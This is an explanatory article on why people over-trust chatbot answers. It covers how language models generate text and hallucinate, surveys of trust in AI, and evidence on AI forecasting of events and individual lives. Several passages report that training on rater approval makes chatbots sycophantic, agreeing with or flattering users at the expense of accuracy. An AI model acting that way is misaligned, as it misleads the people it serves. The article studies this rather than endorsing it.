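# Treating Chatbot Answers as Objective Truth, Including the Belief That AI Can Predict the Future

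## How a chatbot produces an answer, and what it means to trust one too much

Over-trust in chatbots means believing their answers, or acting on them, more than their reliability warrants. A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that replies in ordinary language to what a person types. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites figures showing that by 2025 about a tenth of the world's adults used ChatGPT at least weekly, and that roughly one query in four sought information. Many such questions can be answered from a reference work. But people also ask whether a partner is faithful, whether to leave a job or what next year will bring, and some take those replies as objective truth too. Some even believe that AI can see the future. How wrong they are depends on where the reply comes from and what kind of question they asked.

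### From text to answer

Every chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust those numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The objective is to match the text, and as Bertina and Shakeri (2026) point out in *Irresponsible Counselors*, nothing in that objective refers to truth.

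Often the two coincide. Thousands of documents name the capital of France, and the pattern they leave is strong. A stranger's birthday may appear once, or never. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out what must follow for such facts. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood that a model generates.) They compared writing a statement with an easier task, sorting a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors, and proved that

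err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model generates an error, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements it would misclassify as valid or erroneous. |V| and |E| count the valid and the erroneous statements that would sound plausible. δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and is normally small after pretraining. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, because each true date has 364 false alternatives. So where no pattern separates the true date from the rest, the model must often generate false dates. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that always declined to answer would make no errors, but it would fail to imitate the training text, which is what pretraining rewards.

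In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in autumn. Three popular chatbots, none of them searching the web, each gave a different incorrect title for his doctoral dissertation.

The second stage, post-training, teaches the model to answer questions rather than just imitate text. People rate or compare replies, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. For code and mathematics, a program can often check the results and reward correct ones. Post-training removes many errors, but it also encourages guessing, because most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns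 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8.

Human ratings add their own bias. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones. They also prefer replies that agree with them, a tendency that *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists among the sources of hallucination. Training on such ratings produces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Automatic checks can counter this on mathematics problems, but no such check exists for questions like whether to forgive a sister, so raters' approval has more influence on those answers.

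When a user sends a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Because the draw is partly random, the same question can get different answers. Many chatbots also search the web. The program sends a query and adds what it finds to the text the model is working from. This helps a great deal with recent or obscure facts, but the model still generates the reply in the same way. Yazan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a search tool and asked which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion India-focused fund in 2025. No firm had, but the web held many near misses (other years, other kinds of investor), and one of the model's answers was BlackRock, with working links.

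A sentence such as "the notice period is four weeks" may rest on a statute that the program has just retrieved, on a vague pattern in old text, or on nothing at all, and it reads the same in each case. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that correct and invented replies can both be fluent, confident and coherent. The model does contain some information about how uncertain an answer is. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the probabilities they assign roughly match how often they are right. But the wording of a reply need not reflect those probabilities. The philosopher Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources do not settle whether to believe a chatbot.

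Even so, current chatbots are often reliable on ordinary facts. In November 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that an unreleased Google model had the lowest hallucination rate on one factual benchmark among models that answered at least 45% of its questions correctly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were accurate and reliable. The errors were easy to miss, such as an old figure presented as current or a rule from one part of the UK presented as if it applied everywhere.

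### Three kinds of question

Suppose Nadia is thinking of leaving her job. She asks a chatbot how much notice the law requires her to give, whether it would be selfish to leave her team in the middle of a project, and whether the company will cut her job within a year anyway.

The notice period is an objective truth in the everyday sense, because the law fixes the answer whoever asks and Nadia can look it up. But some questions have a definite answer that a chatbot can't determine. Somebody knows whether a partner is faithful, for example, but a chatbot that has only Nadia's side of the story has no way to find out.

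Whether leaving would be selfish is a personal judgment. Two sensible friends who knew all the facts could still disagree, because one gives more weight to loyalty and the other to ambition. An answer can be objective in a limited sense if it is factually correct, covers everyone affected and is consistent. Beyond that, it depends on how much each value should count, and there is no agreed standard for that. A chatbot's verdict therefore depends on one particular weighting of loyalty against ambition, which is usually left unstated.

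No source yet records whether Nadia will lose her job, so the most anyone can offer is a probability. A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. If comparable companies cut one such post in ten each year, 10% is a fair first estimate. A forecaster is well calibrated if, of all the events given a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so the 10% may still have been a good estimate even if Nadia does lose her job. AI systems have measurable skill at some kinds of forecasting, but a reply that she will lose her job in March is false precision, because nobody can know that so exactly.

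### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, here the expectation that the chatbot's answers are right. Reliance is acting on an answer, whether or not one claims to trust it. Nadia may distrust chatbots on principle and still give four weeks' notice because a chatbot supplied that number and she was in a hurry. Blanchard and colleagues place scepticism and verification between trust and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that a reply may need checking, and verification is checking it, which can fail. In their review, nearly every study measured reliance and few measured scepticism, so many claims about what people think of AI answers are inferred from their behaviour.

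Over-trust, then, means believing or acting on an answer more than its reliability justifies. Under-trust is the opposite mistake, such as rejecting a correct answer because a machine produced it. Calibrated trust is high where the system is usually right and low where it is usually wrong or lacks the information to answer. So no single level of reliance is always correct. In the table, Nadia follows the chatbot 90 times out of 100 in every row (the figures are invented, and the lower two rows show averages).

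| 100 questions of one kind | Chatbot right | Nadia follows | Followed though wrong | Rejected though right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts; she looks each one up | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts; she rejects ten at random | 90 | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| Yes-or-no predictions no better than a coin toss; she rejects ten at random | 50 | 90 | 45 | 5 |

Even if all ten predictions she rejected were wrong, 40 of those she followed would still fail. The table has no row for personal judgments because "chatbot right" would have no agreed meaning there. Trusting a chatbot too much on such judgments means treating one defensible opinion as a finding.

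Yazan and colleagues show uncalibrated trust in practice. They gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen, correct for half the questions and wrong for the other half. Participants could also search elsewhere. One standard deviation more general trust in chatbots multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7 when the chatbot was right and by about 0.7 when it was wrong. Over all the questions, the two effects cancelled out. Most participants also did not separate the answers that needed checking from those that did not, since 82 opened non-AI websites for all six questions and 63 opened them for none. The researchers had picked questions that chatbots tend to get wrong, so the experiment is evidence of how people treat errors but not of how often they encounter them.

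### Why people trust too much

One explanation is that people expect machines to be neutral. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, tested a version of this before chatbots were common. They had 160 people make an airline reservation, and those who dealt with a machine agent were more likely to reveal their credit card details than those who dealt with a human one. The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. According to Penn State, the type of agent made no difference to participants who did not hold that belief. The study measured whether people would disclose card details, which is quite different from whether they would accept a machine's answers as true.

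DeGuia et al. (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, studied LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for health and relationship advice, and several respondents regarded the chatbots as inherently unbiased. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports an August 2026 experiment in which 520 people conversed with a partner labeled either AI or human. The label was associated with whether participants asked the partner to make a personal judgment for them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested the effect of telling people that a chatbot was politically biased. Those who got the stronger warning rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, and their general trust in chatbots fell by 0.10. Chatbots do seem to persuade people partly by appearing neutral, though a warning about some other fault might have had a similar effect.

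People also hold an opposite belief, that machines lack intuition and are poor at subjective decisions. This belief should make Nadia more cautious when she asks a chatbot about loyalty. But Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that a conversational style weakens it, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Their 477 participants asked a question of a supposed health assistant that gave false information. One of the false claims was that ginger can beat chemotherapy as a cancer treatment. The more conversational the assistant's style, the less participants believed in the machine's limits and the more credible they found its answer.

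That result also bears on a second explanation, which is that people take fluency and confidence as signs of knowledge. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements about where towns lie. People judged the statements true more often when the colour of the print made them easy to read, though this had no bearing on whether they were true. The evidence on how a chatbot's manner affects trust is mixed. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues agreed more often with wrong answers when the chatbot was warm and used emojis. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that politeness made people *less* susceptible to invented answers in a difficult quiz. Warmth, politeness and confidence are different things, and a friendlier chatbot does not always make users more credulous.

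It is also plausible that good experience with facts carries over to personal matters. This would resemble the halo effect. In 1920 Edward Thorndike reported that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on others that had little to do with it. A chatbot that has been right about train times and tax forms might gain the same sort of credit. Users would also have less reason to revise their trust, because bad advice about a job, unlike a wrong train time, may never become obvious. There is little direct evidence for this carryover. A test would need to vary the category of content, and none of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed did so. Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, followed active users through four survey waves. Within a wave, people who saw the AI as more intelligent also found it more credible, but she found no support for such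 a mechanism in how the same person changed over time.

The last explanation is that agreement feels like confirmation. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same pair of studies, one for each side, and each group found the study that agreed with it more convincing. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its users, who do not always notice that it is doing so. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), researchers counted how often participants described the AI as objective or unbiased after discussing a conflict with it. In one comment they quoted as an example, a participant called the response "both validating and eye opening" and immediately mentioned "an objective perspective". If Nadia writes that her boss takes her for granted and asks whether leaving would really be so selfish, a sycophantic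 chatbot will repeat her view in calmer prose, and she may well count the reply as a second opinion.

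## What surveys show about trust in chatbot answers

Surveys can measure how many people use chatbots and how much they say they trust them, but are much less useful for judging whether people trust the right answers. Pollsters seldom know what a respondent asked a chatbot, let alone whether the answer was correct.

### Wide use and low stated trust

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 whether they "ever use" a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% said yes and 24% used one daily. The table shows what users said they used chatbots for. It gives the results on two bases, both from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), because news reports often mix them up.

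| Use | Share of all US adults | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 40% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% |

The Pew category closest to questions like Nadia's, "emotional support or advice," is broad. It covers both people who ask whether to end a marriage and people who want help calming down before an exam.

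Small differences between polls of language model use mean little. Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, reported that 52% of American adults used language models in March 2025. Almost a year later, Pew asked a different question and got 49%.

For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 US adults between 19 and 23 March 2026 and asked how much of the time they thought they could trust AI-generated information. Three percent said almost all of the time, 18% most of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. Yet 51% of respondents had used AI to research something they were curious about, 20% had used it for medical advice and 15% for personal advice.

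Many people also read AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot, because search engines now put a generated summary above the results. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports an August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults. Of those who had seen the summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them, but only 6% had a lot, and 46% had little or none. Yet in Morning Consult's *Americans Can't Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025), one adult in ten said they consulted only the summary.

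### What people think happens when they ask

Also in August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot does when it responds. The education researcher Punya Mishra reanalysed the data they released and reports in *How do people think AI works?* (2026) that 45% thought it was "looking up the exact answer in a database". A further 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background wrote each reply. Only 28% picked the correct option, that the system uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next.

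If chatbots did work from a database, every reply would be evidence that somebody had established the answer and stored it. A missing fact would produce a blank, not a plausible mistake, so a definite answer would be a reason to believe it. Suppose Nadia believes chatbots work this way and asks one whether her company will cut her job. If it replies that this will happen in March, she may well assume the date comes from a record, when there is none.

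People who believe a chatbot's replies come from a script would have reason to trust them like an official leaflet, since somebody at the company would have written the words, presumably checked them and could be held to them. But they should also be suspicious of replies about their own lives, because nobody could have written about Nadia's boss in advance.

Mishra suggests that the database belief leads people to place unwarranted trust in chatbots. That is plausible, but his analysis does not compare trust between people who hold the belief and people who don't. The 45% figure may also overstate how many people hold it. The four shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for "don't know", and 42% of the respondents had never used a chatbot, so a fair number were probably guessing. Many chatbots do search the web before answering, so "looking up" is partly right, and the mistake is in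 "the exact answer".

Using chatbots does not seem to correct this misunderstanding. Among regular users, 27% chose the right option and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. Users were also no better than non-users at saying what "hallucination" means when applied to AI (49% against 52%), though someone could know that chatbots get things wrong without knowing the term. In Pew's February survey, 37% of users were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots.

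### Users who call chatbots unbiased

Interviews can help explain why someone would regard a chatbot as neutral, which polls with fixed answers can't do. *Action, Ease & Personalization*, published by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) in January 2026, draws on conversations with 53 people who followed the news and used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 27 were in the United States and 26 in India, according to CNTI's *About This Study*. In a video call of about an hour, each participant shared a screen and talked through questions they were asking a chatbot or had asked one before.

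Some interviewees in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* worried about bias in chatbots, while others thought chatbots were less biased than other sources. An Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library". Another used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to get away from "one-sided opinions" from officials and news channels. An American said chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so could not give biased information.

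Several of these people reasoned that a chatbot draws on many sources, so their slants cancel out. But developers train the models largely on the same media that these people wanted to escape, and the balance of a mixture depends on how much weight each source gets. Only one of the 53 wondered how much of an answer came from each source.

Many interviewees also took links as proof of accuracy. One said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". The false answer about BlackRock's India fund, described earlier, also came with working links. When interviewees did check, it was usually because the stakes were high or the answer clashed with what they already thought. Checking when the stakes are high makes sense, but people who check only what feels wrong will miss false answers that agree with them, which a sycophantic chatbot is likely to give. The most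 common method was to ask a second chatbot, which will not help much if both models learned the same error. Well over half of the interviewees remembered getting inaccurate information, but none of them had stopped using chatbots because of it.

Interviews like these can show which beliefs exist and how people defend them. If one user in ten held a certain view, the chance that it would never come up among 53 randomly chosen users is 0.9⁵³, or less than half a percent. But interviews are poor at measuring how common a belief is. Even a random sample of 53 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and this sample was not random, since CNTI deliberately recruited a wide mix of people. For that reason, CNTI avoided giving the share of users who held each belief. The Media Research Center (2026), an American campaign group that accuses AI companies of political bias, nevertheless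 told its readers that "a majority of AI users in the United States and India" believe chatbots to be unbiased, a claim the interviews cannot support.

### Other countries and teenagers

The Reuters Institute at Oxford University surveys news audiences in many countries every year. In 2026 it found that 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots, well below the 37% who trusted most news most of the time. The figure for chatbots was 44% among people who used them and 17% among those who didn't. Users may trust chatbots because they have found them reliable, or they may have started using them because they already trusted them, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. In Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026), a podcast about the survey, a researcher said that about a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to help evaluate news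 sources.

The best evidence on personal advice comes from Japan. From 16 to 18 February 2026, the secretariat of the government's Consumer Commission ran an online survey of 1,442 generative AI users aged ten and over. It published the results as *生成ＡＩ利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果* (2026) ("Results of a survey on how people use generative AI"). More than half said they trusted generative AI. When asked about its advice on relationships and dealing with other people, 39% said they trusted it, 17% said they did not, and the rest were undecided.

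Trust in the relationship advice varied widely by age. Among girls and women aged 10 to 19, 63% trusted it, compared with 51% of boys and men of that age and 15% of men over 70. About half of the youngest female group used AI to talk over their worries, more than twice the average. In the same group, 44% said they had come to rely on AI too much and spent less time thinking for themselves, compared with 23% of all respondents. Each group had only 103 people, so its figures could easily be off by nine or ten points. The groups were also all the same size, so the overall figures do not represent Japanese users as a whole.

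The Japanese answers also suggest that not everyone sees AI as objective. Over 60% trusted generative AI to give clear answers, but fewer than half trusted it to be impartial. Even so, 30% of conversational AI users said they consulted it to get a third party's opinion.

American adults show a similar but weaker pattern by age. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 26% of those born in 1997 or later trusted AI most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers and 6% of people born before 1946.

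### The "1 in 10" headline and belief in prophecy

In October 2026 the American business magazine Fortune published *The GPT Oracle* (2026) under a headline claiming that "1 in 10 Americans are reviving the pagan practice of prophecy". In the essay itself, anthropologist Webb Keane and AI researcher Ambuj Tewari are more careful. They argue that oracles gain authority partly because nobody can see how they reach their answers, and that chatbots are similarly opaque. The headline's figure comes from their opening paragraph, where they cite Pew for the statement that 10% of Americans use chatbots for emotional support or companionship.

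Gottfried and colleagues instead reported 10% for emotional support or advice and, as a separate item, 4% for companionship. Neither item measures belief in AI predictions. A man who asks ChatGPT how to comfort a grieving friend belongs to the 10% whether or not he thinks it can predict the future.

No pollster seems to have asked a representative sample, at least in English, Japanese or Korean, directly whether AI can predict the future or what will happen in their own lives. Such a poll would not be hard to run. YouGov, a British polling firm, once asked Britons the equivalent question about horoscopes, and 8% believed they could predict the future.

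The number of people who think AI can see the future is unknown. The closest evidence is a press release from the Japanese company cocoloni, summarised in PR Times' *AI Fortune-Telling Experience Exceeds 50% Among People in Their 20s* (2026). Of 1,020 people surveyed online in April and May 2026, 34% had tried AI fortune-telling, including more than half of the youngest group. These figures measure use, and people often try fortune-telling without believing in it. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 30% of US adults said they consulted astrology, tarot cards or a fortune teller at least once a year, and most of them did it just for fun.

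### How people rely on answers they say they distrust

The gap between trust and use exists partly because the two figures describe different people. In Pew's February survey, 45% of non-users gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason for not using chatbots, and people like them lower any average for the whole population. This effect can be strong. In the Reuters Institute's figures, trust is 44% among users, 17% among non-users and 20% overall. A rough calculation from these numbers suggests that eight or nine of every ten people behind the overall figure do not use what they are rating.

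This can't be the whole explanation, though. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 51% had used AI for research, and 21% trusted it most or almost all of the time. Even if everyone in the 21% had used it for research, that would leave 30 of the 51 points, or at least 59% of the people who had researched something with AI, who did not say they could trust it most of the time, sampling error aside.

Some respondents who said they trust AI "only some of the time" may be using it sensibly. A system can be good on tax deadlines but can't tell whether a partner is faithful, and a person can ask it only about the deadlines. Other respondents may have been thinking of something other than chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of adults named chatbots as the first technology that the word "AI" brought to mind, and 8% named robots or science fiction. Quinnipiac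 had described AI to its respondents as technology that creates text and images and makes decisions. Someone thinking of fake videos could answer "hardly ever" and still believe what ChatGPT told her about her lease.

Convenience probably explains much of the rest. When Quinnipiac asked people to imagine an AI tool proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both AI and a human, and only 3% would rely on the AI alone. But getting a second opinion takes no effort in an imaginary case. The people CNTI interviewed could open the sources with one click and mostly did not. General distrust has little effect on behaviour if each answer looks fine and checking it takes five minutes.

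Self-reports also depend on people noticing and remembering what they did, and reported chatbot use can differ from recorded use. In Pew's August survey, 13% were unsure how often they came across AI summaries in search results. Browsing records capture some of what people miss or forget. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) found that around six in ten people tracked for a month had landed on a search page with such a summary. But these records don't show whether people read the summaries or believed them.

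The larger omission is that none of these polls compared people's trust with the accuracy of the answers they had received, so their results don't separate calibrated trust from over-trust. One person may believe AI about tax deadlines but doubt it about her marriage, and another may do the reverse, yet both could truthfully tell a pollster that they trust it some of the time.

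## How well AI can predict events and individual lives

The best AI systems now forecast public events, such as elections and company results, about as well as the best human forecasters. Models that predict what will happen in one person's life do far worse, and are often barely more accurate than guessing the average for similar people. Trust in an AI prediction should therefore depend on how accurate AI has been on many earlier questions of the same kind.

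### How to score a forecast

A useful forecast states a probability, which researchers can compare with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score:

(forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing about the questions can score 0.25 on each one by answering 50%.

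The Brier score also penalises overconfidence. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says f, the average score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and (f − p)² is zero only when f equals p. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and "this will definitely happen" scores 0.30. The confident forecast scores worst, even though it is right 70% of the time.

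A forecast can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose again that companies like Nadia's cut one post in ten. A forecaster who gives every employee a 10% chance of losing their job is well calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. Another forecaster works out that a sixth of the employees have a 50% chance and the rest have 2%. Her forecasts are equally well calibrated, but their average score is about 0.06, and Nadia can learn from them whether her own risk is above or below the average.

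A single outcome can't confirm or refute a forecast of 70%, because that forecast allows for both results. Suppose Nadia thinks the true chance of an event is equally likely to be 70% or 50%. If the event happens, her confidence in the 70% figure should rise to 58% (0.7 ÷ 1.2). If it doesn't, her confidence should fall to 38% (0.3 ÷ 0.8), so she learns little either way. Even over a hundred forecasts of 70%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually see between 61 and 79 of the events happen.

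Contests with few questions can mislead. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with a lot of random error beat a perfect one 24% of the time over 50 questions. In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment compared its superforecasters' predictions for 16 races with prices on Polymarket. Good Judgment is a firm that sells predictions by superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. With Alaska still undecided, the superforecasters stood to score 0.086 if the Democrat won there and 0.108 if the Republican did, compared with 0.101 and 0.130 for Polymarket (lower is better). That one race could change the superforecasters' score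 by 0.022, more than their 0.015 lead over Polymarket if the Democrat won.

Larger collections of forecasts are much more informative. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often the events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

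### AI against people and markets

Testing AI on past events can mislead, because the training text may already contain the results. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, describes other ways for answers to leak. For example, researchers may misjudge when a model's knowledge ends, or a search tool may return misdated articles. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not work well either. So someone who asks a chatbot to "predict" an old election is mostly testing what it has retained from training.

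The main live tests avoid this by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe one of them, ForecastBench, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* It poses 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from databases, such as whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a certain world record in a month. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether the United States will report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before the end of the year. The organisers wait 50 days before ranking a new system, so that enough questions have resolved.

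Language models have overtaken ordinary people on this test. By October 2025, the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, was still behind the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081 (lower is better).

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that this gap had probably closed. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench now scores forecasters from 0 to 100. Higher scores are better, and 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. Also in July, Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reported overall scores of 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for the company's own Foresight-v3,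 which ranked fourth. On the market questions alone, Cassi's system had 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6 by 11 August, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* called the comparison unfair. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, working largely alone, while the AI systems kept improving and answered later questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself acknowledges that its statistical method for comparing results across the two sets of questions becomes less reliable over time.

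Another weakness of the market questions is that entrants see a recent market price for each one. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus calculated that a system could score 70.9 just by submitting the price. Of the 527 entries he tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none reliably beat it once he allowed for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own plain models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Much of the apparent foresight on these questions therefore comes from the people who placed the bets.

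A more recent comparison comes from Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, where a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs ("bots") answer the same questions in the same months. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. One question in the spring 2026 tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus uses its own score instead of the Brier score. Zero is a tie, and a negative number means the Pros did better.

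| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is far too close to name a winner (p = 0.935), but it doesn't prove an exact tie. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the data would fit a true gap of about six points in either direction. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so near-parity holds for the best systems but not for AI forecasters in general.

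These systems do much more than a chatbot answering a typed question. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. Metaculus instructs its own, simpler bots to consider how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. Its prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Only one of these simpler bots, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a news search, reached the top 20 in the spring tournament.

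de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks that AI's main advantage is the sheer amount of research it can do. A system from Preseen, a forecasting company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another. He also says that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished Summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots.

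Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude trailed the specialised systems by about six months. He also reported that AI had done significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought it was still worse at these than top superforecasters. Many personal questions are conditional. Nadia, for example, would like to know what will happen to her career if she leaves, compared with if she stays.

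Human and AI forecasters also struggle to predict AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the top forecasters of both kinds gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. Alexander lists this forecast among their failures. One miss would prove little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but he says forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

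### Predicting one person's life

Researchers have also tried to predict what will happen to particular people, usually with far more data than any chatbot user types in. The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. In the challenge, 160 teams used data from a child's birth to age nine to predict six outcomes for American families when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data came from a study of children born in 20 cities between 1998 and 2000. *Prenatal Particulate Matter Exposure Is Associated with Saliva DNA Methylation* describes how the study's researchers used medical records, home visits and surveys of parents, teachers and the children.

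*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that even the best models reached an R² of only around 0.2. R² is the proportion by which a model reduces the squared error, compared with predicting the average for everyone. An R² of 0.2 shrinks the typical error by only about a tenth, since √0.8 is about 0.89. For a yes-or-no outcome such as eviction, the squared error is the Brier score. The invented forecaster who sorted Nadia's colleagues into 50% and 2% groups would have an R² of about 0.36, well above what any of the teams achieved.

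Complex models also predicted barely better than very simple ones. Their predictions clustered near the average, so they did little to distinguish the children who would struggle from those who would do well.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that predictions of many life outcomes can beat chance but will probably be poor with the data typically available, especially for young people and marginalised groups. It argues that some outcomes may become more predictable with larger datasets and more informative measurements, so the current limits don't prove that lives are inherently unpredictable.

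Later researchers used methods closer to those behind chatbots. life2vec, a Danish model published in late 2023, treated a life as a sequence of recorded events, such as jobs and diagnoses, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. Its developers used it to predict outcomes such as early death. Building a model like this from scratch takes an enormous dataset, so *LifeSentence* (2026) adapted an existing language model by training it on life events written in ordinary language.

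Lives are still hard to predict, even with better methods. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) reports that thousands of models trained for each of hundreds of life outcomes predicted those outcomes poorly. The study covers many more outcomes than the Fragile Families Challenge, so it is stronger evidence about life outcomes in general. But its models were all trained on one survey dataset, and a dataset with other information might allow better predictions.

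Language models do better at predicting how a person will answer a questionnaire. Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a model that tries to answer as a particular person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a project called Twin-2K-500, in which the models had more than 500 answers from each person. They predicted other answers with 71.7% accuracy on average, about 88% of the accuracy of predictions based on people's own earlier answers. These figures imply that people repeated their earlier answers only about 82% of the time.

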